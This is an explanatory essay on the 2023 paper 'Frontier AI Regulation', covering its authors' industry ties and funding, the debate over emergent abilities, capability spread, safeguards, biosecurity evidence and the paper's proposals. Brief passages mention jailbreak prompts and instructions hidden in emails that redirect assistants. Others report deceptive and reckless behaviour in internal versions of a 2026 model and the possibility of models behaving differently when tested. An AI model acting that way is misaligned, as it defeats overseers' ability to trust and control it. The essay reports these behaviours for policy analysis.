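# The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" and its reception

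## Who wrote it, and what did authorship commit them to?

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments should write separate rules for frontier AI models, which they defined as foundation models capable enough that they might pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and enforcement that might extend to licences. The paper came out on 6 July 2023 with twenty-four authors, some of whom worked for companies that such rules would bind.

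The table counts each author once, under the institution that comes first in his or her entry.

| Type of institution | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their research labs | 7 | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage (OpenAI); Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho (Google DeepMind); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Sara Hooker (Cohere For AI) |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 3 | Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager |
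| Other think tanks and non-profits | 6 | Anton Korinek (Brookings Institution); Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience); Tim Fist (Center for a New American Security); Duncan Cass-Beggs (Centre for International Governance Innovation); Ben Chang (Andrew W. Marshall Foundation); Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project) |
| Universities | 6 | Shahar Avin (Cambridge); Justin Bullock (Washington); Tantum Collins, Yonadav Shavit (Harvard); Gillian Hadfield, Noam Kolt (Toronto) |
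| Law firm | 2 | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf (Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld) |

Seven is a low count of the company ties. Hadfield also had OpenAI among her affiliations, and Shavit did his share of the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI. With those two, nine authors had a tie to an AI developer, and for five of the nine that developer was OpenAI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that studies AI policy, gains a fourth author in the same way, because Korinek listed it after Brookings and the University of Virginia. (A numbering slip in the paper puts Whittlestone at Cambridge. On the page that Anderljung and colleagues have on OpenAI's website, she is at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.)

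None of the authors came from Anthropic or Meta, though they thank Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, for feedback. Meta's absence matters more to the paper, which uses Meta's language model LLaMA as an example of how fast models spread, with no author from Meta to respond. Users had posted LLaMA's weights (the trained parameters) on public websites within a week of its announcement. Consumer groups and trade unions are missing too, although the authors wanted consumer representatives in any process that sets safety standards. Every university represented is American, British or Canadian, which fits the authors' admission that much of their discussion applies most directly to the United States.

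### Contribution levels and the disclaimer

Authorship formally committed these people to very little. According to the author note, they contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which could mean writing, editing, research, detailed feedback or attending a workshop on a draft. One co-author may therefore have written whole sections while another only discussed a draft at a workshop.

The note divides the authors into three levels. Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe are at the top, credited with writing, research, convening the group and setting the paper's direction. Barnhart, Korinek and Whittlestone come next. They also convened the group and set the direction, but are credited with editing and detailed input rather than writing and research. The other 18 have no individual credit beyond the general description. This ranking is a better guide to influence than the headcount. Two of the three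 at the top level worked at OpenAI, and half of the six who set the direction worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The note includes a disclaimer that, because the group was so large, being an author does not imply endorsing every claim or that an author's employer endorses the paper. Horvitz's name therefore did not commit Microsoft to the paper, and it committed Horvitz himself to only part of it. The disclaimer makes the paper harder to use as evidence of expert agreement, because readers cannot attribute any particular "we believe" or "we expect" to any particular author. Hooker, for example, later published a critique of compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Her co-authors had suggested such a threshold as an initial way to identify frontier models, but given the disclaimer, her critique did not contradict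 anything she had signed.

The disagreements inside the group show only faintly. In a closing section Anderljung and colleagues list their main uncertainties together with "areas of disagreement between the paper's authors", and they attribute exactly one position to a faction: some authors would have defined frontier AI by the novelty of its capabilities instead of by their danger. The other open questions carry no such label. They include:

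- how dangerous advanced models will become, and how soon
- whether training them will go on requiring resources that only a few organisations have
- how well anyone can identify the risks in advance
- whether strict rules would drive developers abroad
- whether future models will help attackers more than defenders.

Some of these points must have divided a group that ranged from company staff to academics, but the authors do not say which ones they disagreed on and which they were all unsure about. They also "tentatively believe" that their approach is compatible with beneficial innovation, and they warn against the concentration of power in licensed companies, the abuse of government powers, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

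Two authors said more soon after publication, when a reader concerned about catastrophic risk complained online that the proposals lacked ambition. Bullock replied that it had been "no easy task to find common ground" and that the group had looked for points its members could agree on, which meant leaving out ambitious new policy tools. Anderljung conceded that writing with many co-authors on a contentious subject often weakens the recommendations. He went further than the paper himself, and thought something like licensing or prior approval would be needed for deployment, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models. He thought cloud providers might have to check that customers buying more than a certain amount of computing power held the relevant licence. He said he was unsure about much of this, partly because the requirements a regulator would impose on developers were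 still so immature.

Bullock said he was not speaking for the team, and Anderljung's comments were also personal. Still, their comments are a reason to read the paper's hedges as the product of bargaining. The authors present licensing as one option among several and reserve it for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches look inadequate. But at least one of the three people at the top level thought governments would need something like it.

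### Did the paper speak for industry?

Four days after publication, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, observed that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by investors in those two companies. He included this in one sentence of *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a long essay against licensing, and did not document it. The author list is enough to support the first part of his claim, since seven of the 24 authors had a direct tie to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For the second part, about funding, several of the institutions publish who funds them.

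The corporate money is easiest to see at Brookings, the Washington think tank where Korinek worked. Brookings (2023) listed Microsoft, by then a major investor in OpenAI, in its top band of contributors for the second half of 2022, at $2 million and above, and Google at $500,000 to $999,999. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank that employed Fist and was Anderljung's second affiliation, has similar donors. For the year from October 2023, CNAS lists Microsoft and Amazon at $500,000 or more and Google at $250,000 to $499,999. That year began about three months after the paper appeared, so the list is weak evidence of who was funding CNAS in the summer of 2023.

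GovAI says that its donors are philanthropic organisations and individuals, and that most of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Before the paper, Open Philanthropy had recommended $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI's research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. It recommended another $1.5 million in general support in a further grant. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Center for a New American Security since at least July 2022, and later recommended $8,324,325 over three years for work on AI policy, according to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules require staff with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions to themselves.

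Some reporters treated Open Philanthropy as close to "industry". In October 2023 Fortune (2023), summarising an investigation by Politico, described it as tied to leading AI firms including OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics in that story, however, feared that the network was pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks. Their concern was about a shared outlook rather than profits. A funder that files these grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" has its own reasons to want strict rules, whether or not they suit OpenAI. Howard's remark therefore accurately describes who paid whom, but it does not show that donors shaped the text, and none of these disclosures links a donation to the paper.

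OpenAI's statements to governments about licences are better evidence. On 12 June 2023, 24 days before the paper, the company answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models. It said developers might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe, and licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. The company also suggested licensing at the level of the computing provider, as an additional means of enforcement.

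The comment closely resembles the paper. Both focus on models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and both justify licensing by pointing to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, in that order. Joint drafting, or having some of the same people work on both texts, would explain this, and three of the paper's authors were OpenAI employees. It is harder to establish which text was the source. The comment appeared first, but a paper with 24 authors and a workshop behind it was almost certainly in draft by then.

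Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023) reported on 20 July that OpenAI had drafted a set of policy commitments after a White House meeting on 4 May, and that the memo backed government licences for anyone who wanted to develop advanced AI systems. OpenAI had by then held much the same position in public for more than five weeks, so the memo did not reveal a hidden agenda behind the paper.

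"Frontier AI Regulation" asked for less on licensing than OpenAI did, which suggests it was not simply OpenAI's position under an academic cover. OpenAI proposed a licence for creating models. Anderljung and colleagues began with a licence for wide deployment, treated one for development as a possible complement, and warned that licensing present-day systems could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A sceptic can reply that a company with a head start loses little by asking for licences, and that OpenAI asked for them only on future models, not on the products it was then selling. That is a fair point about OpenAI's motives, but it does not settle whose idea licensing was, since people outside the companies wanted it too. The paper quotes Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in favour of a licensing regime, and cites a January 2022 poll in which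 52 percent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance.

The authors also let critics review the paper before publication, which lobbyists rarely do. Howard began his essay as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses like those that computer-security teams commission. Leung and Anderljung agreed to the exercise and gave him drafts, and Shavit, a co-author, helped him sharpen his attack. The authors thank Howard in their acknowledgements, but his essay shows that he still disagreed with the paper. The long list of people thanked is therefore evidence only that the authors consulted them.

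The authors warn of regulatory capture, since rules that draw on private-sector expertise may lean towards industry. They recommend detailed input from academia and civil society before any government starts to implement their proposals. The paper itself drew on private-sector expertise at every level of contribution, so by their standard it was a first draft for others to contest.

In the same online exchange, Anderljung wrote that loud calls for regulation from industry can be counterproductive, because people may suspect ulterior motives, especially where the rules would be onerous. He saw the paper's main value as bringing together a fairly broad coalition from many organisations to make the case. Because the breadth of the author list was part of the argument, Howard's sentence about the authors' ties had some force even without documentation. The coalition covered many institutions,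 but the six people who set the paper's direction came from a much narrower range.

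## Why did the authors want separate rules for frontier models, and have their reasons held up?

Many of the AI rules that governments had passed or proposed by 2023 applied to organizations using AI in particular settings, such as police forces and operators of critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues saw value in such rules but expected them to miss some of the worst risks, because a general-purpose model can end up with almost anyone, including criminals and hostile governments, whom no sector regulator supervises. They therefore based their case for separate rules on three problems: models can have dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted, safeguards on a released model can fail, and capabilities spread quickly.

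These problems make each other worse. A developer that knew what its next model could do would have time to prepare safeguards, and one whose safeguards always worked could release a dangerous model without much harm. If copies took decades to appear, a developer could also correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. Anderljung and colleagues thought developers could not rely on any of these conditions, and concluded that regulators should act from the development stage onwards. Research since 2023 gives good support to their view that capabilities are hard to predict, but much less to their view of how close severe harm is.

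### Can anyone predict what the next model will do?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and developers call the model's error at this task its loss. Loss falls so smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation that they can forecast a large model's loss from those of small ones. Specific abilities looked less predictable. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues relied on this work and gave examples of abilities that had improved abruptly in several models, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

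None of those is dangerous, but the authors feared that a dangerous skill could arrive in the same way. A developer might train a model expecting a modest improvement and get one that could help someone develop a weapon. The developer might also fail to notice, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform.

The main objection was already in circulation when the paper appeared. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Many benchmarks, however, give credit only if the whole answer is right. For an answer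 of K tokens, the chance of that is roughly p^K. (This treats the tokens as independent, which the authors admit is not true, though the approximation fits the published curves.)

With a ten-token answer, the arithmetic works out as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
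| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When per-token accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises by 49. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so a researcher who tested it on 200 questions would most likely see no correct answers and conclude that the model lacked the ability. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady improvement all the way down the table.

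Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two arithmetic tasks on which earlier researchers had reported emergence. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump disappeared, although the models' answers were the same. When they kept the exact-match score but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

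Anderljung and colleagues replied in an appendix that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, for example, and a sum by whether the answer is right. They added that a forecaster has to choose a smooth measure before knowing which one will track the ability of interest. A wrong sum could be scored by how close the number is or by how many steps the model got wrong, and the two measures would lead to different forecasts.

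The point about all-or-nothing scores is true, but it does not answer the objection. Anyone who knew the first column of the table could have calculated the second, so a curve can be steep and still be predictable. The paper's argument depends on whether forecasters have a dependable smooth measure for the abilities they worry about, and on that question the authors' other point has held up well.

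Some of the best evidence for it comes from the critics. The three of them and six other researchers studied multiple-choice tests, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified a step in the scoring that makes results much harder to predict. A model gives every possible continuation some probability, and the probability of the correct answer rises reliably with training computation. On the benchmark used as the main example, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. But a multiple-choice test is scored only on the options offered, so the result also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong ones. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only those options, the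 share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 percent. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

For example, suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 percent, while the probability of one wrong option rises from 5 to 25 percent. The larger model gives the right answer more probability but now gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that using the Brier score, a squared-error measure, did not restore the lost predictability. In the mirage paper, switching to that score had made emergent abilities vanish. The two results are compatible, since a score can be free of sudden jumps and still be hard to forecast, but the later result removes much of the reassurance a regulator might have taken from the earlier one.

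Other researchers went further and argued that the jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected that a continuous score can improve without any gain in ability. They give the example of two models whose answers don't depend on the question. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the same option averages a Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its confidence evenly averages 0.75, which is half the error because lower is better. They concluded that abilities emerge when loss reaches a "tipping point" that continuous metrics cannot remove. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this finding in its account of the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the idea that emergence disappears when the metric changes,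 and cites tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation as counterexamples.

Tipping points, if they exist, only partly help forecasters. Loss is predictable, so a developer that knew the tipping point for an ability could predict which of its future models would cross it. But researchers locate a tipping point by comparing models on both sides of it, so they can't locate one for an ability that no model has yet shown.

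In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped. Small choices in the experimental set-up also affected the results. On one reading-comprehension test, the researchers reversed the apparent ranking of two training datasets by measuring loss on a different body of text. Performance on a common-sense test scaled smoothly in one research group's set-up but went up and down in another's.

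Anderljung and colleagues feared only one of those five kinds of irregularity, the jump. The 39 percent figure therefore shows that forecasts of single abilities often fail, but not that the failed forecasts were usually too low. These studies also used ordinary academic tests and did not measure any dangerous skill. The models in the multiple-choice study had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion of the largest GPT-3 model.

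Anderljung and colleagues claimed in 2023 that overall performance improves smoothly, while particular capabilities can be surprising. Later measurements of overall performance roughly fit this claim. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and finds that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, though it warns that the trend may already have changed. Anthropic keeps a similar index of its own models. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, the index followed a remarkably clear line until Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored above it. He was not surprised, since Mythos was larger than its predecessors.

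Mythos Preview is also the clearest recent case of a dangerous skill that nobody set out to teach. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, that its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and that the company limited its release. This kind of skill was foreseeable, since Anderljung and colleagues had noted that a model good at writing and debugging code could also find weaknesses in software. It was harder to foresee how skilled the model would be, and its level of skill determined whether Anthropic could release it widely.

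### Do models gain abilities after release?

A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it. Anderljung and colleagues listed five ways of getting more out of a finished model:

- fine-tuning, which means further training on data for a particular task
- telling the model to work through a problem step by step
- giving it tools such as a calculator or a search engine
- having another model search for better prompts
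- building it into a larger program.

Some of these techniques are very simple. For example, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question noticeably improved results, and users found such tricks after the developers had finished testing. A safety test at release can only use the methods known at the time, so its result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how large these gains are in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of computation used in pre-training, the initial training on broad data, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of adapted versions exceed, in effect a ceiling on what people had achieved with that much computation. Before adaptation, models already scored close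 to this ceiling on tests of knowledge but well below it on hard mathematics and following instructions, where most of the achievable performance came from work done after pre-training.

The ceiling for mathematics also kept rising. Later models scored higher than the researchers had expected, based on earlier models, for the same amount of pre-training computation. On four of the six benchmarks, by contrast, when the researchers fitted a ceiling to one period, the share of models under it in the next period was within two percentage points of the intended share. The performance people can get from a given base model seems fairly settled for knowledge but still growing for mathematical reasoning.

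These figures support the authors' warning most strongly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can apply each new method as it appears. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict fine-tuning and repeat its tests. Many of the largest gains, however, have come from developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, meaning its developer had trained it to work through problems at length before answering. The 2023 list included such reasoning as a prompting technique for users, but it had since become part of how companies train their models.

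### Can developers make a released model safe?

Developers try to train models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 this worked only some of the time. Anderljung and colleagues noted that users had found prompts that made chatbots ignore their developers' restrictions, and that attackers could hide instructions in an email for a model-based assistant to follow. Faults could also go unnoticed. Years after GPT-3 was first deployed, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The authors acknowledged progress on such problems but considered reliable control of powerful models largely unsolved.

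Two problems would remain even with better engineering. First, a developer has to guard against capabilities it does not know about. If it never discovers that a model can help with some crime, it will not train the model to refuse. Second, harm often depends on facts the developer cannot see. A request for persuasive copy might come from a company or a propagandist, and a search for a software flaw might come from an attacker or the person who has to fix it. Nearly every restriction on bad uses therefore blocks some good ones, so a developer cannot simply make its safeguards stricter until the danger is gone.

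By 2026 Anthropic was assessing its models separately from their safeguards. In its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. If that is right, much depends on the safeguards, because their failure could give real help to a weapons programme. In 2023 a failed safeguard usually led to an offensive or embarrassing answer, since the authors could still say that no deployed model appeared to have capabilities as dangerous as those they had in mind.

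Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, in addition to relying on refusals. It gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and it funded $100 million worth of use. Choosing the users instead of trying to judge each request was a practical way to deal with good and bad uses looking alike. It also suggests that Anthropic did not trust safeguards enough to offer the same model to everyone.

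Safeguards against misuse do not address a model that misbehaves on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined Anthropic's documents in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic described the final version of Mythos Preview as "greatly improved" over earlier internal versions, but added that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". This matches the authors' position in 2023 that techniques were improving but reliable control remained out of reach.

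### How fast do capabilities spread?

A safeguard on the developer's own servers covers only the copies of a model that the developer runs. Anderljung and colleagues described three ways a capability could spread beyond the developer's control: the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or another group builds something equivalent.

| Original | What followed | Time | How it spread |
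|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia) | Fake faces on social media accounts | Immediate | Nvidia published the model |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Weights on public websites | About 1 week | Users broke the terms of access |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | About 3 months | Researchers trained LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | Another company built a stronger model |
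| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Researchers rebuilt and published it |

The authors warned that these cases may not be typical or the earliest of their kind, and that some are harmless or beneficial. OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists a free tool that ran faster than the original.

These examples need more caution because the times measure different things. The "immediate" time for StyleGAN reflects Nvidia's decision to publish it. Alpaca imitated ChatGPT cheaply, but "Frontier AI Regulation" notes in a footnote that later research found the method falls short of the larger model. Gopher's seven months run from the announcement of GPT-3 to when DeepMind appears to have developed Gopher, which it did not announce until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. DeepMind was also one of the world's leading AI companies, which a regulator could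 easily find, so Gopher shows that rivals catch up, which is a different concern from a dangerous model reaching criminals.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model fits the argument best. Meta had tried to control access by giving the weights only to researchers who applied. After the leak, people could get a copy without matching Meta's budget or skill, and Meta could not withdraw the leaked copies or update their safeguards.

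Since then open release has become routine. For their study of performance ceilings, Zhang and colleagues evaluated some 2,400 open-weight models, concentrating on releases between April 2024 and March 2026, including models from OpenAI and Google. Many such models are adaptations of a much smaller number of base models. A developer that publishes one base model therefore loses sight of many descendants, each of which may have different abilities and weaker restrictions. (Whether open release does more good than harm overall is a separate dispute.)

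In its plan for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assumed that the capability would spread. The selected organisations were to repair their software before that model, or "another one like it", became widely available. In 2023, "Frontier AI Regulation" had compared dangerous models to software vulnerabilities, which researchers keep secret until the affected company has had time to fix them. Three years later, Anthropic was doing almost exactly this with an entire model. The delay is useful only if the selected organisations finish their repairs before someone else builds a comparable model.

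### Will frontier models stay expensive to train?

Rules for a handful of developers would achieve little if anyone could train a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals partly relied on training remaining costly, and that regulators would otherwise have to concentrate on dangerous uses and on defences. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in computation. The authors estimated that a model trained with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of training computation) would cost around $100 million or more. Running a finished model costs far less. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 for a million tokens of output, so someone could easily afford to misuse such a model without being able to build one.

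The authors expected the newest and best models to go on costing more even as last year's level of performance got cheaper to reach, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A rule that follows the frontier could then keep applying to a few rich companies, while models that were once dangerous enough to regulate came within reach of many more people.

The evidence supports the authors on the first point. Mowshowitz said Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend partly because of its size, which suggests that a company could still get ahead in 2026 by training a bigger model.

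Zhang and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether older capabilities were coming to require less computation. If the computation needed for the same performance were falling rapidly, newer models would beat the best scores of older models trained with the same amount. They did in mathematics but barely did on the four stable benchmarks, which suggests that developers still needed more pre-training to get better results in those areas. But the study compares each period only with the next, and most periods are three months long, so it could miss slow improvement that adds up over time. It also leaves out the computation used after pre-training, the stage that produced the gains in mathematics.

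Alpaca's low price is misleading. The Stanford researchers spent less than $600, but they started from Meta's finished model and from answers that OpenAI's model had written, so the figure covers only the cost of adapting expensive work that others had already paid for. Such cheap imitation depends on somebody continuing to train large models and on others getting access to the results. It is therefore a bigger problem for controlling copies than for the assumption that frontier models are expensive to develop.

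### Does the risk begin before release?

Product regulators usually step in when a company wants to sell something. Anderljung and colleagues thought that would be too late for frontier models, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Companies also test models with outside workers and use them internally before any launch, so development and deployment are hard to separate. The authors also mentioned the possibility, more speculative in 2023, that a model might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

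Experience with Mythos Preview supports the point about internal use. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported involved earlier internal versions, which the public never had. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before its staff could use it more widely for autonomous work, but the most worrying behaviours emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. Tests required only at launch would have come after these incidents. But Anthropic found the behaviours because it was monitoring the model, and it had time to improve the model before outsiders received it.

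In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations outside the companies. This happened without anyone stealing a model or misusing a finished product. The disclosures give people who want rules at the development stage, possibly including licences, stronger evidence than anything in the 2023 paper, which had to argue from what might go wrong. They are evidence about where risk can arise, but they do not establish that the resulting harm would be catastrophic.

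### How strong is the evidence of severe harm?

The authors' case depends on harms more severe than any yet seen from a deployed model, as they acknowledged. Their first example of a sufficiently dangerous capability was allowing a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. Researchers have since tested part of that idea in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the procedure for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and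 OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 percent). The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who used the models more did no better on cell culture, the only task where enough people succeeded to compare. These results were a useful correction to a policy debate that had relied heavily on models' high scores in written biology tests.

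The trial does not prove that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better at cell culture, 68.8 against 55.3 percent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

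The trial's researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even a participant who completed all of them would not have shown that they could carry out a whole project alone. But the trial may understate how much models can help, because it used models from mid-2025 and gave participants only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

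Other studies show the same gap between written and practical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which access to a model made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. It contrasts these with a 2026 study of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The review concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. If so, a lack of practical laboratory skills is still a considerable barrier for novices, however well they question a model.

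Developers have become more worried in their assessments of their own models. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Outsiders have reason to be careful with such statements, since a company assessing its own product may want to look safe or powerful. But Anthropic said both that the model stayed under the threshold and that it could seriously help some attackers, which is hard to explain by either motive alone.

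Anthropic was concerned about well-resourced attackers, whereas the 2023 paper's example was a non-expert. This difference matters because the authors reserved licensing for cases with evidence of large-scale risk. The novice trial does not provide that evidence. Anthropic's judgement comes closer, but it concerns a smaller number of people, who already have money and may already have expertise.

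## What did the paper propose?

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regime in which governments would help create safety standards, gather enough information to know what developers were doing, and make developers follow the standards. They also drafted a first set of standards, since a regulator would otherwise have none to enforce.

They were much surer of some parts than of others.

| Measure | How strongly the authors backed it |
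|---|---|
| Safety standards written by many parties | Governments should support this work now |
| More information for regulators | Governments should strengthen existing efforts now, by a mix of voluntary and compulsory means |
| Voluntary certification | A useful start, but probably not enough |
| A supervisory authority that can punish developers | An option to consider |
| A licence to deploy a model widely | An option to consider, for the highest-risk activities only |
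| A licence to develop a model | A possible addition to the deployment licence |

"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that companies would probably not regulate themselves well enough, so governments would have to step in. It did not commit to a particular method of enforcement. In a summary for GovAI's website, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that suitable rules "may even include licensing requirements", but they left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time.

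### Who would write the standards?

A safety standard describes what a careful developer does, precisely enough for someone else to check. Anderljung and colleagues wanted such standards to begin with developers trying out safety measures together with academics and civil society. The measures that worked would become accepted good practice. National and then international bodies could turn them into formal standards, which legislators could eventually make compulsory. The authors wanted at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to take part.

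European product law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. Legislators set a general requirement, such as that a product be sufficiently robust, and technical standards define what that means. This approach is attractive for AI because experts can revise a standard without waiting for a new law. But whoever has most influence over the standard also influences the law, and in 2023 much of the relevant expertise was inside the companies.

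Measurement was a harder problem, because nobody had reliable and comprehensive tests for the capabilities that worried Anderljung and colleagues. A standard that required developers to test for them would therefore have revealed little. "Frontier AI Regulation" called on governments to put money and people into testing. Governments could pay for research on the risks of frontier models, give academics access to computing power, and develop test methods in fields such as defence, health care, finance and hiring. They could also create a market for auditors by refusing to buy high-stakes AI systems that no independent auditor had checked.

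None of this requires a new regulator or any new power over companies, which probably explains why the authors could recommend it without hedging.

### How would regulators find out what developers were doing?

"Frontier AI Regulation" called its second building block regulatory visibility, meaning that a regulator knows who is building which models and how. It described several ways to get this information, some of which rely more on a company's honesty than others.

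A government could begin by giving companies a common format for publishing details of their models and how they developed them. It could then make disclosure compulsory, as the United States did in 1934, when Congress required listed companies to file regular financial reports. Regulators or outside firms could audit a developer against an established framework for managing risk. Finally, the law could protect employees who report safety problems to the authorities, since a whistleblower may be the only source for something a company left out of its reports and the auditor didn't know to ask about.

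Collecting this information is itself risky, because a regulator's files on the most capable models would be worth stealing. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to ask only for what they clearly needed, limit how long they kept it, and show it to few people. That is sensible, but an agency that holds few details has less to check a company's claims against.

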